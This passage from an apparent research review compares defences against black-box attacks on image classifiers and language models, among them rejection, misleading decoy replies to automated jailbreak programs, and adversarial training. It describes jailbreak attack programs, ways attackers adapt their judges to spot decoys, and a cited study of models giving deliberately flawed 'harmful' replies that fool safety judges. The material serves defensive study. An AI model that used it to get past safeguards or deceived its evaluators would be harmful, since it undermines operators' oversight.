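In the two CIFAR-10 tests, D-ADD's detector accepted only 0.03% and 5.7% of the attacker's queries. A random label also contains no information about the true class, so it avoids the leak in Prediction Poisoning. But if the defence draws a new label each time, an attacker can use the repetition test to find and discard the random answers.

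D-ADD still assumes that an attacker's pictures are, as a group, less like the training data than an honest user's. An attacker with some realistic pictures can mix them in with the others. Suppose the detector accepts a group if one picture in ten looks like an honest user's. By Mei and colleagues' formula, an attacker with 1,000 realistic pictures can then follow each one with nine others and get true answers to all 10,000. A window of five queries would reduce this to 5,000, but smaller windows also make the statistics less reliable. Attackers may also be able to exploit new accounts, since D-ADD fills each new window with training images so that honest newcomers don't get random labels.

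*Model-Guardian* (2025) instead trains a detector to tell real images from synthetic ones, and the interface adapts its answers to the user's record. The defence is aimed at attackers who have no data and so generate all their queries. It isn't mainly designed to stop attackers who send ordinary photographs from the internet.

### Rejecting the same queries

An operator could use any of these detectors to reject queries instead of misleading the sender. A rejection removes an example from the attacker's training set and leaves the others correct. For example, if the confidence threshold that accepted 34% of the CIFAR-100 pictures rejects the rest, an attacker needs about 145,000 queries to collect 50,000 true labels. At the 2023 prices that Feng and colleagues used, the extra queries cost about $95 to $145.

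If the interface returns a wrong class instead, 50,000 queries yield about 17,000 true labels and 33,000 false ones, and the attacker can't tell which are which. Sending more queries doesn't improve that ratio. This is the best argument for using misdirection against copying, and it fits a result from learning theory that a learner who can tolerate wrong answers can also tolerate the same number of missing ones. The attacker also learns from rejections which pictures are unlike the training data, and so which kind to look for next.

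The advantage disappears if the attacker can tell which answers are false, for example by their confidence or by repeating queries. *Black-Box Dissector* shows that a copy can do well even if the attacker doesn't filter them out. Kariyappa and Qureshi compared their defence with others that alter the scores but not with rejection, so they didn't measure how much false labels add over rejecting the query. Misdirection also gives honest users with unusual inputs a wrong class.

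Rejection alone would prevent copying only if it removed nearly all of the attacker's examples. Wang, Yang and Ding found that an attacker could copy text classifiers built on language models such as BERT, and get similar accuracy, with only 5% as many queries as the original had training examples.

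## Do misleading replies hinder automated attacks on language models?

Many operators of language models add a safety filter, a classifier that labels each reply harmful or harmless before the user sees it. If the filter flags a reply, the interface can send a refusal or a decoy that looks like what the attacker wanted but contains nothing usable. The attacker never sees the filter's label and has to infer it from the text they receive.

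Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, call rejection "detect-and-block" and misdirection "detect-and-misdirect". They study automated jailbreaks, in which software tries to get replies that the safety rules forbid. One model writes the requests, and another, the judge, scores the replies. The attack then builds on the requests whose replies scored well. A person checks a few of the judge's picks to see whether the replies are really harmful and usable, but this takes time, so the attacker relies on the judge for the rest.

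### Error rates on both sides

The analysis uses six quantities:

- q is the share of the model's replies that are harmful before filtering.
- β_D is the share of harmful replies that the filter misses.
- α_D is the share of harmless replies that the filter flags.
- β_A is the share of harmful replies that the judge fails to recognize.
- α_A is the share of ordinary harmless replies that the judge mistakes for successes.
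- γ is the probability that the judge accepts what the interface sends after the filter has flagged a reply.

The attacker needs to know how far to trust the judge's picks. Their predictive value η is the share of picks that are real successes:

η = R / (R + F + M)

- R = qβ_D(1 − β_A), the harmful replies that the filter misses and the judge picks
- F = (1 − q)(1 − α_D)α_A, the harmless replies that the judge picks by mistake
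- M = γ[q(1 − β_D) + (1 − q)α_D], the decoys that the judge picks

With refusals, M is 0, because the analysis assumes that the judge recognizes every refusal.

Suppose the model writes 100,000 replies and 1% of them are harmful. The filter misses 10% of the harmful replies and flags 1% of the harmless ones. The judge misses 10% of the harmful replies it sees and makes no other errors. Of the 1,000 harmful replies, 100 get past the filter and the judge picks 90. If the interface replaces the flagged replies with refusals, the judge picks nothing else, so all of its picks are harmful.

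If the system sends decoys instead of refusals, they replace 900 harmful replies and 990 harmless ones. A judge that accepts 80% of these 1,890 decoys adds 1,512 worthless picks. The attacker then has 1,602 picks, of which 5.6% are real. More than half of the decoys replaced harmless replies, and the same filter errors would send decoys to honest users.

### The limit on success with K checks

If the attacker checks K picks, the chance that at least one is real is at most

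1 − (1 − η)^K

however many requests the attack sends. In the example this is 5.6% for one check, 25% for five and 50% for twelve.

The worst case for the operator is q = 1, where every request would produce a harmful reply if there were no filter. The limit then becomes

1 − (1 + β_D(1 − β_A) / (γ(1 − β_D)))^(−K)

With the same error rates, the limit is 11% for one check and 44% for five. Refusals impose no such limit. Each request has a probability β_D(1 − β_A), which is 9% here, of producing a success that the judge recognizes, so 50 independent requests have a 99% chance of producing at least one.

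However, this limit applies to a single round of the search. An attacker who runs 20 independent rounds like the one in the first example, with one check in each, has up to a 69% chance of success. Decoys therefore don't rule out success, but in that example they raise the number of checks the attacker needs per real success from one to about 18.

The formula also assumes that the filter and the judge make their errors independently once we know whether a reply is harmful. Soosahabi and Namsani justify this by noting that the attacker can't influence the filter's decision about a reply that already exists. That isn't enough to make the errors independent, because some replies may be hard for both the filter and the judge to recognize.

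### What a refusal gives away

Most refusals use predictable wording, so even a crude judge can discard them. Under detect-and-block, this is enough for an attacker's success to approach certainty over repeated requests, as long as each request has some minimum chance of working. The attacker doesn't have to learn anything from one request to the next.

Refusals might also guide the search by showing which requests fail, much as rejections helped attackers find the thresholds of stateful image defences. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence. It records when PAIR, a published attack program, got past a filter on incoming requests. Of the attacks that eventually succeeded, 12% had done so by the first step, 36% by the third, 80% by the fourth and all by the fifth. The total had to reach 100% because failed attacks were left out. The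 count also includes no attacker that ignored the refusals, so we can't tell whether PAIR learned from them or just had more tries.

### How the decoys are made

Soosahabi and Namsani call their method contextual misdirection via progressive engagement, or CMPE. After the filter flags a reply, a small language model writes a substitute in three parts:

1. An opening of one or two sentences that sounds cooperative.
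2. A passage of about 200 words. The software shuffles the words of the request, adds some connecting words, and has the model expand the result into coherent text. The passage stays near the topic but gives no instructions.
3. A follow-up question, which makes the reply look like part of a willing conversation.

The shuffling has a safety purpose. Ordinary models often refuse to process such requests, so the researchers used a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed. When they simply told this model to write a misleading reply, some of the replies were genuinely harmful. The judge gave these replies lower scores overall than CMPE's. Leaving out the follow-up question lowered CMPE's scores.

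### Estimates from 500 requests

The researchers prepared one harmful reply and one decoy for each of 500 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. Six judges scored every reply ten times. The table gives the resulting error estimates. StrongREJECT and PAIR are sets of scoring instructions for a general language model, and the other three are classifiers trained for the task.

| Judge | Harmful replies missed | Decoys accepted |
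|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT with GPT-OSS-120B | 1.1% | 62.7% |
| StrongREJECT with Llama 4 Scout | 8.5% | 73.8% |
| PAIR with GPT-OSS-120B | 2.3% | 85.2% |
| HarmBench classifier | 5.4% | 42.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.9% | 98.0% |
| GPTFuzz classifier | 20.6% | 71.5% |

These are average scores treated as probabilities. A decoy that always scores 3 out of 5 counts as accepted 60% of the time, although a judge with a cut-off of 4 would never accept it.

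Soosahabi and Namsani then put these estimates into their formula for 30 pairings of a filter with a judge, allowing 100 requests and one check. With refusals, the upper limit on the attack success rate was often close to 100%. With decoys, it was at most 16.5%, and below 10% in 27 pairings. In one pairing, replacing refusals with decoys lowered the limit from 41.3% to 0.4%.

These calculations probably use too low a miss rate for the filter. The researchers kept a harmful reply only if at least four of the six judges scored it above 0.75 on average, and they edited the 47 that fell short. They call the resulting miss rates cautious because a judge that misses little helps the attacker. But they also use the same rates for the filter, where missing little helps the defender. When the filter's miss rate is small, the limit with decoys rises almost in proportion to it.

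The independence assumption also looks doubtful. With Llama Guard as the filter and refusals as the answer, the limit was about 95% or higher against each of the other five judges. It was 0.1% when Llama Guard was also the judge, presumably because it missed the same replies in both roles.

### Attacks run from start to finish

The stronger evidence comes from complete attacks. The researchers ran three published attack programs, PAIR, GPTFuzz and AutoDAN-Turbo, on the first 50 AdvBench requests. The targets were Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, and the Llama 3 version with its refusals removed. Llama Guard 3 filtered the replies in every run. When a program reported success with a decoy, the researchers confirmed that the decoy was harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 assessed the other reported successes, and a person settled disagreements.

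| Attack and target | Refusals: claimed | Refusals: verified | Decoys: claimed | Decoys: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz, Vicuna | 23 | 10 | 48 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz, Llama 3 | 22 | 10 | 48 | 1 |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 8 | 5 | 43 | 0 |
| PAIR, Llama 3 | 12 | 5 | 47 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Vicuna | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Llama 3 | 13 | 8 | 26 | 0 |

Each figure is out of 50. Across all 300 runs per policy, verified successes fell from 41 to 1, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The individual zeros are less precise, since no successes in 50 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

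The table also shows that judges make mistakes even without decoys. Only 41 of the 84 claims under the refusal policy were real, so the worked example overstated the attacker's success by assuming that every pick was real. With decoys, 1 of 217 claims was real.

Both researchers work for Keysight Technologies, which sells security-testing products, and they tested their own method. They published the code and checked the final replies, which makes the result easier to trust but doesn't replace a test by someone else. None of the independent studies below repeats the CMPE experiment.

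#### How much depends on stopping early?

An attack program usually stops when its judge classifies a reply as a success. GPTFuzz ran for 34 to 38 iterations on average against refusals, but only 6 or 7 against decoys. An attacker with time to check would reject a false success and make the program continue, but nobody did this in these tests.

*D-Judge* (2026) tests this directly for a related defence, which rewrites the model's replies without changing their meaning so that the attacker's judge misreads them. The defence reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that runs over whole conversations, from 73.0% to 30.8% when the attack continued after a top score. In a separate test with a judge that was told replies might have been rewritten, the rate fell from 72.2% to 17.0%. The defence evidently benefits a good deal from early stopping but doesn't depend on it entirely. Soosahabi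 and Namsani's results for AutoDAN-Turbo on Vicuna fit this. Most of those runs used up their budget without accepting a decoy and still produced no verified success, though there had been only three successes with refusals.

### Attackers who expect decoys

An adaptive attacker can tell the judge to look for decoys. Soosahabi and Namsani instructed PAIR's judge to give low scores to cooperative but useless replies. They also sent each apparently successful request three times and required two of the three replies to pass. On Vicuna, 35 of the 50 runs still ended with a decoy, compared with 43 before these changes. The attack had 2 verified successes against decoys and 5 against refusals, a difference that could easily be due to chance in samples of 50.

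The attacker can also combine judges. The table gives three voting rules over the six judges and the limit on success under each if the filter misses 5% of harmful replies.

| Judges that must agree | Cut-off score | Decoys accepted | Harmful replies missed | Limit, one check | Limit, five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 0.7 | 71% | 3% | 6.7% | 29.3% |
| 4 of 6 | 0.7 | 42% | 10% | 10.1% | 41.4% |
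| 4 of 6 | 0.9 | 8% | 18% | 35.0% | 88.4% |

Soosahabi and Namsani call this a trade-off, because stricter rules also discard real successes. The trade strongly favors the attacker, who loses about a sixth of the real successes but removes nearly nine tenths of the decoys. A better filter helps the operator more reliably. If the filter misses only 1%, the strictest rule gives the attacker at most 9.4% with one check.

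#### What independent tests of judges found

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) provides the best independent evidence that decoys can fool a judge. The researchers told more than 80 language models to answer harmful requests with text that looked dangerous but was deliberately flawed. More capable models wrote better fakes, and convincing fakes fooled all eight judges tested, including two designed to separate willingness from accuracy.

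A different kind of detector, which reads the model's internal values, flagged over 99% of fake replies from three open models and fewer than 5% of ordinary ones. A black-box attacker has no access to those values, but in a test with mathematics questions, monitors that read the model's written reasoning did about as well on average. If a model writes its own decoys, an interface that displays its reasoning could therefore expose them.

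Panfilov and colleagues also tested fake replies as a defence, using 50 requests to the open model Qwen3-32B. The attack software soon obtained replies that looked harmful, but the internal detector classified 96% of them as fake. The researchers nevertheless advise against training models to give fake replies, which may hide weaknesses only for a while and give operators a false sense of security. A model trained to deceive could also start deceiving on other topics.

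Other tests make it less clear that the advantage will last. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) changed the wording around 600 replies without changing their content. Most of the eight judges barely reacted, and tone changes alone flipped at most 2.1% of verdicts. Telling one vulnerable judge to ignore tone made the manipulation about ten times less effective. A cooperative tone alone is therefore unlikely to explain why judges accept CMPE's decoys so often. The decoys' text about the topic probably matters more, and it may be harder for a judge to discount.

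*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges' verdicts with human labels. Judges that broke the assessment into parts did better, but replies that weren't refusals remained much harder to classify than refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 replies checked by people and found that judges did only slightly better on average than a coin toss. Many attackers' judges will therefore be unreliable even if nobody is trying to mislead them.

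Attackers can recognize decoys far more often when they know the typical features. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test of an automated hacking agent against honeypots, which are fake computer systems that lure intruders. The agent identified 97% of them when its instructions listed what to look for, and 19% when they didn't. Those honeypots were publicly available and had known features. Decoys made with the published CMPE recipe may also be easy to recognize, because they all have the same three parts.

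### Comparable defences

Zhao and colleagues' defence, ProAct, starts when the model refuses a request. A second model receives a short summary of the request and generates a decoy, often a meaningless string of symbols presented as encoded instructions. A stand-in for the attacker's judge evaluates the decoy and identifies what gives it away. The second model then revises the decoy until it passes or the limit on attempts is reached.

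Some of their tests compare refusals with decoys when the operator also uses a filter. The table gives the average success rates of attacks on GPT-4.1-mini across four sets of harmful requests. DAGR is another published attack program.

| Filter checks | Attack | Refusals | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| requests | DAGR | 55% | 20% |
| requests | X-Teaming | 66% | 30% |
| replies | DAGR | 46% | 37% |
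| replies | X-Teaming | 15% | 1% |

Decoys helped in every row, but much less for DAGR when the filter checked replies. Without an added filter, results varied widely between models. On one set of requests, X-Teaming still succeeded 80% of the time against Qwen2.5-32B, down from 95%. ProAct has no effect when the model complies without refusing first.

These figures come from the attack programs' own reports, so they may include some of the false successes that Soosahabi and Namsani's final checks removed. Zhao and colleagues also gave 100 decoys to judges that hadn't been warned about them. GPT-4.1-mini rated the decoys 4.80 out of 5 for compliance and GPT-5 rated them 4.52, so using a newer model without a warning made little difference.

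*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses four cooperating modules to delay an attacker, give vague replies, record the conversation and coordinate the response. In 100 attack conversations, success rates ranged from 5.7% on GPT-4 to 14.0% on Llama 3.1, compared with 11.8% and 22.2% under the best competing defences. The reported share of misleading replies was 53% to 67%. Judges scored replies from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 meant a misleading reply. Because these judges recognized the replies as misleading, the result doesn't show that an attacker's judge would have believed them.

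The *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) instead uses decoys to help the trigger identify attackers. The system offers harmless bait over several turns and checks whether the user pursues it.

### When the attacker can check every result

Soosahabi and Namsani exclude attackers who can check every attempt directly and easily. Someone who wants a secret key, for example, can try the one in the reply. Such attackers can make many checks, so the limit on success no longer constrains them much.

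This exclusion matters for AI agents, which use tools and act for their users. If an attacker tries to make an agent send out a private file, a misleading reply can't change whether the file arrives. The paper reports experiments only on written replies and leaves tests on agents with tools to future work.

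## Do these defences cost attackers more than they cost honest users?

Researchers usually measure the burden on attackers by counting queries, and the harm to honest users by the fall in clean accuracy on a test set. Both measures can be far off, because an attacker may lose an account after only a handful of queries, and a few users may get wrong answers most of the time even when average accuracy falls only slightly.

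### The price of a flagged query

Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if a content filter puts it in a forbidden class. Because a flagged query can lead the platform to slow down or suspend the account, they define the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Here Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, c₀ is the base cost of each query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flagged query.

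Earlier label-only attacks keep Q_total low and ignore Q_flagged. In tests on ResNet-50, the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of their queries. (ImageNet has no forbidden classes, so the researchers treated the class of the original picture as forbidden.)

Searching in small steps from the permitted side reduces the share of queries that are flagged, because each flagged query then yields ten bits. The checks on randomly shifted copies, which make up most of HopSkipJump's queries, are harder to improve. About half of the copies land on the forbidden side whatever the attacker does, so each flagged query yields only about two bits. The redesigned HopSkipJump replaces every 20 of these checks with one distance measurement.

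The table compares the original and redesigned attacks at the same median change to the picture. RayS is a label-only attack that shifts every pixel up or down by the same amount. OPT and Sign-OPT are older attacks related to HopSkipJump.

| Attack | Flagged queries, original | Flagged queries, redesigned | Increase in unflagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 244 | 103 | 3.4 times |
| OPT | 4,975 | 686 | 352 times |
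| Sign-OPT | 1,528 | about 840 | 387 times |
| HopSkipJump | 953 | about 610 | 1,419 times |

Across all their tests, the redesign cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Whether that helps an attacker overall depends on how much worse a flagged query is than an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from the rules Facebook and Twitter published in 2023 that it is roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as bad. Facebook, for example, restricted an account for a day after seven violations but allowed 1,000 photos in a single album. At those ratios, the redesigned RayS is clearly better for the attacker than the original. The redesigned HopSkipJump saves about 340 flagged queries but adds more than a million ordinary ones, so it is better only if the ratio reaches several thousand.

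They also attacked a commercial nudity detector. RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The redesigned version needed 311 queries, 38% more, but only 79 were flagged. If each account were banned after seven flagged queries, the attacker would need about 25 accounts for RayS and 12 for the redesigned version. These account numbers are estimates because the detector's operator didn't penalize flagged queries.

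An operator can also count a query that triggers a stateful defence as a violation. This would make the redesigned attacks harder to run, because they send long sequences of nearly identical permitted pictures, which stateful defences are designed to detect. An attacker who faces both kinds of monitoring has to choose between more forbidden answers and more similar queries. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test stateful defences, so the size of this effect is unknown.

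The operator's answer also affects how well an attacker can manage the risk. After a rejection, the attacker knows that the account probably has another violation on its record and can switch to a new one in time. A wrong class can hide the violation from the attacker until the operator acts. Lee and colleagues list possible responses to a detected attack, such as banning the accounts, reporting them to the authorities or examining the queries. None of these requires telling the attacker anything at the time of the query.

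### Tests that flatter the defence

Some published defences look hard to attack only because of how researchers tested them. The simplest error is to stop an attack at its first rejection, which explains most of Blacklight's perfect record against SurFree.

Another error is to count every rejection as a success for the defence. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided it in *Robust Privacy* when they studied model inversion, in which an attacker uses a classifier's answers to reconstruct typical examples of its training data, in this case faces. Their defence adds random noise to many copies of each query and returns the class that most of the copies receive. Classifiers of this type often abstain when the vote is close. They turned abstention off because otherwise the attack might fail only for lack of an answer, which they call a "trivial defense".

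When the defence returned a label for every query, the attack success rate fell from 73% to 21% while accuracy stayed at 98.4%. Adding more noise lowered the success rate to 4% but reduced accuracy further. Because no query was rejected, these reductions must come from the labels returned. Replacing labels at random was much less effective, leaving the attack success rate at 71% with accuracy at 95.4%.

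These results are about inversion and don't show how well the defence would stop someone looking for an adversarial example. In a separate test of model copying, the copy's accuracy fell, but so did the original classifier's.

Operators may reasonably count a rejected attack as a failed one, but an interface that rejects everything has an attack success rate of zero. A low rate therefore means little unless the researchers also report how many honest queries the defence rejected. Jin and colleagues did this in another experiment, on medical insurance records, where they wanted to prove that small changes to a record couldn't change its class. As they increased the noise, abstentions rose from 0.09% to 8.12% and accuracy fell from 99.84% to 81.95%.

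Language model tests have an extra source of error because the replies are often graded by another model, which may refuse to grade them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 replies. These replies were about as long as the others, and none was a refusal by the model under attack. Counting them as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence. The same tests show why counting blocked prompts can mislead, since an attack that passes a filter succeeds only if the model then produces something harmful. Without a safeguard, attacks with fluent text succeeded 74% of the time. A guard model reduced this to 3%, but five of the other six safeguards made no difference beyond the margin of error.

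An evaluation may also credit a guardrail with refusals it didn't cause. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a guardrail's measured benefit was statistically significant in either three of four settings or none, depending only on what text the guardrail could read during scoring. The attack, prompts, guardrail and judge stayed the same. Testing with a stronger attack wouldn't have revealed this error.

### Nine defences against attackers who adapt

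Many defences have been tested only against attackers who did not adapt to them. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) measured how much adapting helps the attacker against nine defences, on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes. All the attackers trained a substitute, used it to build adversarial examples and submitted these to the defended classifier. The non-adaptive attackers trained the substitute on the original labels. The adaptive attackers trained it on the defended classifier's answers instead, so that it would imitate the defence as well.

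On Fashion-MNIST, the adaptive attack's success rate was at least 20 percentage points higher than the non-adaptive attack's against seven of the nine defences. Testing without adaptive attackers would have made those seven look considerably more effective.

To measure the benefit of a defence, the researchers took the share of adversarial examples it handled correctly and subtracted the share that an undefended network got right. On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points against the adaptive attackers. The two exceptions on CIFAR-10 were the only two that could reject an input:

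- The Odds are Odd, or Odds for short, adds noise to several copies of a picture and rejects the picture if its logits change in an unusual way.
- BUZz sends the picture through several networks, each of which first applies its own fixed, secret transformation. It returns a class only if all the networks agree.

BUZz's networks tend to disagree near the decision boundary, which creates a buffer zone without measuring distance. Mahmood and colleagues think rejection helps by depriving attackers of training data, since a substitute model without a class for rejected pictures can't learn from them.

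Both defences substantially reduced accuracy for honest users. The table uses the CIFAR-10 results from *Beware the Black-Box* for an attacker who had all the training data and used the method that worked best against the undefended network. It includes BUZz with two and with eight networks and, for comparison, Feature Distillation, which compresses each picture before classifying it. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that one query in 1,000 is an attack.

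| Defence | Change in clean accuracy | Gain under attack | Honest answers lost per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUZz, two networks | −7.7 points | +49.3 points | 156 |
| BUZz, eight networks | −17.1 points | +66.7 points | 257 |
| Odds | −21.4 points | +31.9 points | 669 |
| Feature Distillation | −21.5 points | +13.8 points | 1,554 |

For eight networks, the calculation is 999 × 0.171 / 0.667, so at this attack rate the defence is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than 257 times as much harm as one lost honest answer. That could easily be true of a malware scanner, but probably not of a program that sorts holiday photographs. If a fifth of the queries were attacks, gains and losses would be about equal even if a successful attack and a lost honest answer were counted as equally harmful.

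The result for BUZz calls for some caution, since Mahmood and some of the other researchers had developed the defence themselves. They also left out query-only attacks such as HopSkipJump and RayS because random noise tends to defeat them, but that reason doesn't apply to BUZz, whose transformations are fixed. As with any other buffer zone, an attacker could search for the point where its answers turn from a class into a rejection. The 66.7-point gain is good evidence that BUZz protects against attacks using substitute models, but little evidence of how it would fare against a direct search.

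### Most of the flagged queries are honest

Honest queries usually far outnumber attacks, so even a trigger with a low false positive rate can flag more honest queries than attacks. Suppose a service gets one million queries, 1,000 of them from attackers, and its trigger detects 90% of those. The table shows the results at the two false positive rates that Feng and colleagues measured for Blacklight, first with its default threshold and then with a stricter one.

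| False positive rate | Attack queries flagged | Honest queries flagged | Honest share of flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 900 | 1,998 | 69% |
| 0.9% | 900 | 8,991 | 91% |

At a false positive rate of 0.2%, detecting every attack query would only reduce the honest share from 69% to 67%. To reduce it to 50% at the original detection rate, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%.

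A person who spends one minute reviewing each flagged query would need about 48 hours at the lower rate and 165 hours at the higher one. They would spend most of that time on queries from honest users.

Counting by account makes the numbers look better for the operator. The 1,000 attack queries might all come from one run of HopSkipJump, while the false positives are probably spread over many users. A rule that restricts an account only after several flagged queries can use this difference. Suppose the limit is seven, as in Facebook's rule, and an honest customer sends 1,000 queries before the count resets. If false positives are independent, the customer has a 0.5% chance of reaching the limit at the 0.2% false-positive rate, and a 79% chance at 0.9%. The rule therefore protects occasional users much better than large customers, who can lose most of their protection if the threshold for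 flagging queries is made slightly stricter.

### Visible rejections and silent errors

An honest user who sees a rejection can complain or look for an answer elsewhere. Retrying may not help if the defence is stateful, so the operator needs to offer another way to get an answer.

A user who gets a wrong class may act on it. For example, a doctor may wrongly rule out a disease, or a shop may block a legitimate payment. Nobody complains at the time, so the operator may not find out about the error either.

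Users can't easily tell a deliberately wrong answer from an ordinary mistake. Hu and colleagues tested the typed decision model Jev, without any attack, by repeating questions it had already answered correctly. It got 4 of 2,388 repeats wrong, or 0.17%. A trigger with a false positive rate of 0.2% that always returned a wrong class would therefore more than double the error rate on such questions. A user could guard against the model's random errors by asking three times and taking the majority answer, but that wouldn't work if the defence gave the same wrong answer each time.

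Chow's penalties, 1 for a wrong class and c for a rejection, can show when misdirection is worth this harm. Let g be the extra harm that a wrong class prevents, compared with a rejection, for each attack query the trigger catches. Misdirection is better only if

g × (attack queries caught) > (1 − c) × (honest queries flagged)

In the example with a million queries, suppose c is 0.1. At a false positive rate of 0.2%, g must be above 2.0, so misleading the attacker once must prevent more additional harm than two wrong answers to honest users cause. At a rate of 0.9%, g must be above 9.0.

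This requirement is hard to meet for attacks with many queries. If someone copies a model with 50,000 queries, one false label prevents only a tiny part of the harm, though an early false label in a search for the boundary can prevent more. If a misleading "permitted" label gets a forbidden post published, g is negative.

Defences that aren't designed to mislead can also cause silent errors. *VisualJevBench* (2026) tested six existing defences on typed decision models that answer questions about pictures, including where in the picture an object is. The four that alter every picture before the model sees it stopped between 17.77% and 28.00% of otherwise successful attacks. Of these four, median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median value of its neighbourhood, performed best on average, but it also made 13.89% of previously correct location answers wrong. Users who receive these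 wrong answers get no warning that a defence has interfered with their query. The other two defences, both safety filters, stopped fewer than 9% of the attacks on average.

### Users missing from the test set

Clean accuracy is an average, so it can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of honest queries are photographs taken at night, and the defence returns a wrong class for half of them. The people who send these photographs can't rely on the service, but overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, and the measured loss is zero if the test set contains no night photographs.

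Test accuracy is most likely to understate the harm to honest users when a defence reacts to unusual inputs. Adaptive Misinformation deliberately misleads anyone whose picture looks unlike the training data, so its reported accuracy loss of under 0.5% is weak evidence of how honest users with such pictures fare. The number of these users depends on who uses the service, and an operator can't estimate it from a standard test set that comes from the same collection as the training data.

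Lee and colleagues describe a different trigger, Boundary Detection, that detects accounts whose queries often receive nearly equal scores for the top two classes. Attackers who search along the boundary send many such queries, but so might a birdwatcher who asks only about species that are hard to tell apart. The trigger would count these queries as evidence of an attack, even though this user may need the classifier more than others do.

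The order and timing of queries also matter for stateful defences, as the camera frames in Lee and colleagues' tests showed. A security camera that sends a frame every ten seconds sends 8,640 a day. If nothing moves, nearly every frame after the first may count as a collision. In the example with a million queries, this one customer could add almost as many false positives as the 0.9% rate produces among everyone else.

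A limit on flagged queries per account also hurts such customers most. The 79% chance in the earlier example assumed independent false positives, but a camera's false positives come in a row, so it would reach a limit of seven within about a minute and a half. An operator could exempt known cameras, but an attacker who gained access to an exempt account could then send similar queries unnoticed.

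Operators can find many of these problems by replaying their own traffic in its original order through the defence, then comparing false positive rates between groups of users. For misdirection, they also need to check what users did with the wrong answers, because users will report only some of the damage.

### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't need a trigger. The network gives every query its real answer, so there are no special answers for attackers to detect and no false positives. But the network is less accurate for all users. In the PredCoin tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 8 to 9 points.

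*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested how well this protects ImageNet classifiers from black-box attackers, using 5,000 pictures and letting attackers change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels. The table gives some of the attack success rates. LGV builds its adversarial examples on a substitute, while TREMBA and BASES combine several substitutes with queries to the target. The last column covers four larger networks that were also trained on more varied pictures and extensively pretrained.

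| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Four larger trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 79.0% | 16.1% | 8.6–8.9% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.1–1.5% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.0–1.4% |
| LGV | 90.1% | 2.9% | 0.9–1.1% |

The ResNet-50 in the middle column uses a defence from 2020, so even fairly old adversarial training stopped most of these attacks. The protection also doesn't depend on keeping the network's parameters secret. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that mostly use those parameters, succeeded on 44% of pictures against the ResNet-50 and 26% to 28% against the larger networks.

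However, the gap between ordinary and trained networks narrowed when attackers were allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels and twice as many queries, and Square Attack reached a success rate of 79%. Using published robust networks as substitutes also raised the success rate of BASES against one of the larger networks from 1.26% to 12.55%. SignFlip, the only label-only attack in these tests, succeeded on 4.3% of pictures against the trained ResNet-50, but it also did poorly against the ordinary one. The much faster label-only attack of Liu and colleagues came later.

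One way to recover accuracy for honest users is to combine a robust network with an ordinary one. In a study by Djilani and colleagues, a combined classifier ranked second against AutoAttack, but several black-box attacks, including BASES, succeeded against it more often than against older networks with plain adversarial training. They suspect that the ordinary network is the cause, because attackers usually build their substitute models from ordinary networks. Strong performance against attackers who know the parameters therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to black-box attacks.

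A trigger can affect honest users much less than adversarial training does. If adversarial training lowers accuracy by 8 points, about 80 of every 1,000 honest queries lose their correct answer. Blacklight at its default threshold rejects about 2 in 1,000, but on CIFAR-10 it gave little protection against attackers who learned from its rejections. Attackers can't avoid adversarial training by spacing their queries further apart or by ignoring suspicious answers.

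Operators can combine these defences. Mahmood and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison because it can be added to almost any of the others, which would have made it hard to tell which defence provided the protection. A trigger in front of an adversarially trained network could make each query riskier for the attacker, while the network makes each query less likely to succeed. Honest users would then face the drawbacks of both, and operators would still need to measure the trigger's false positive rate on those users' actual traffic.
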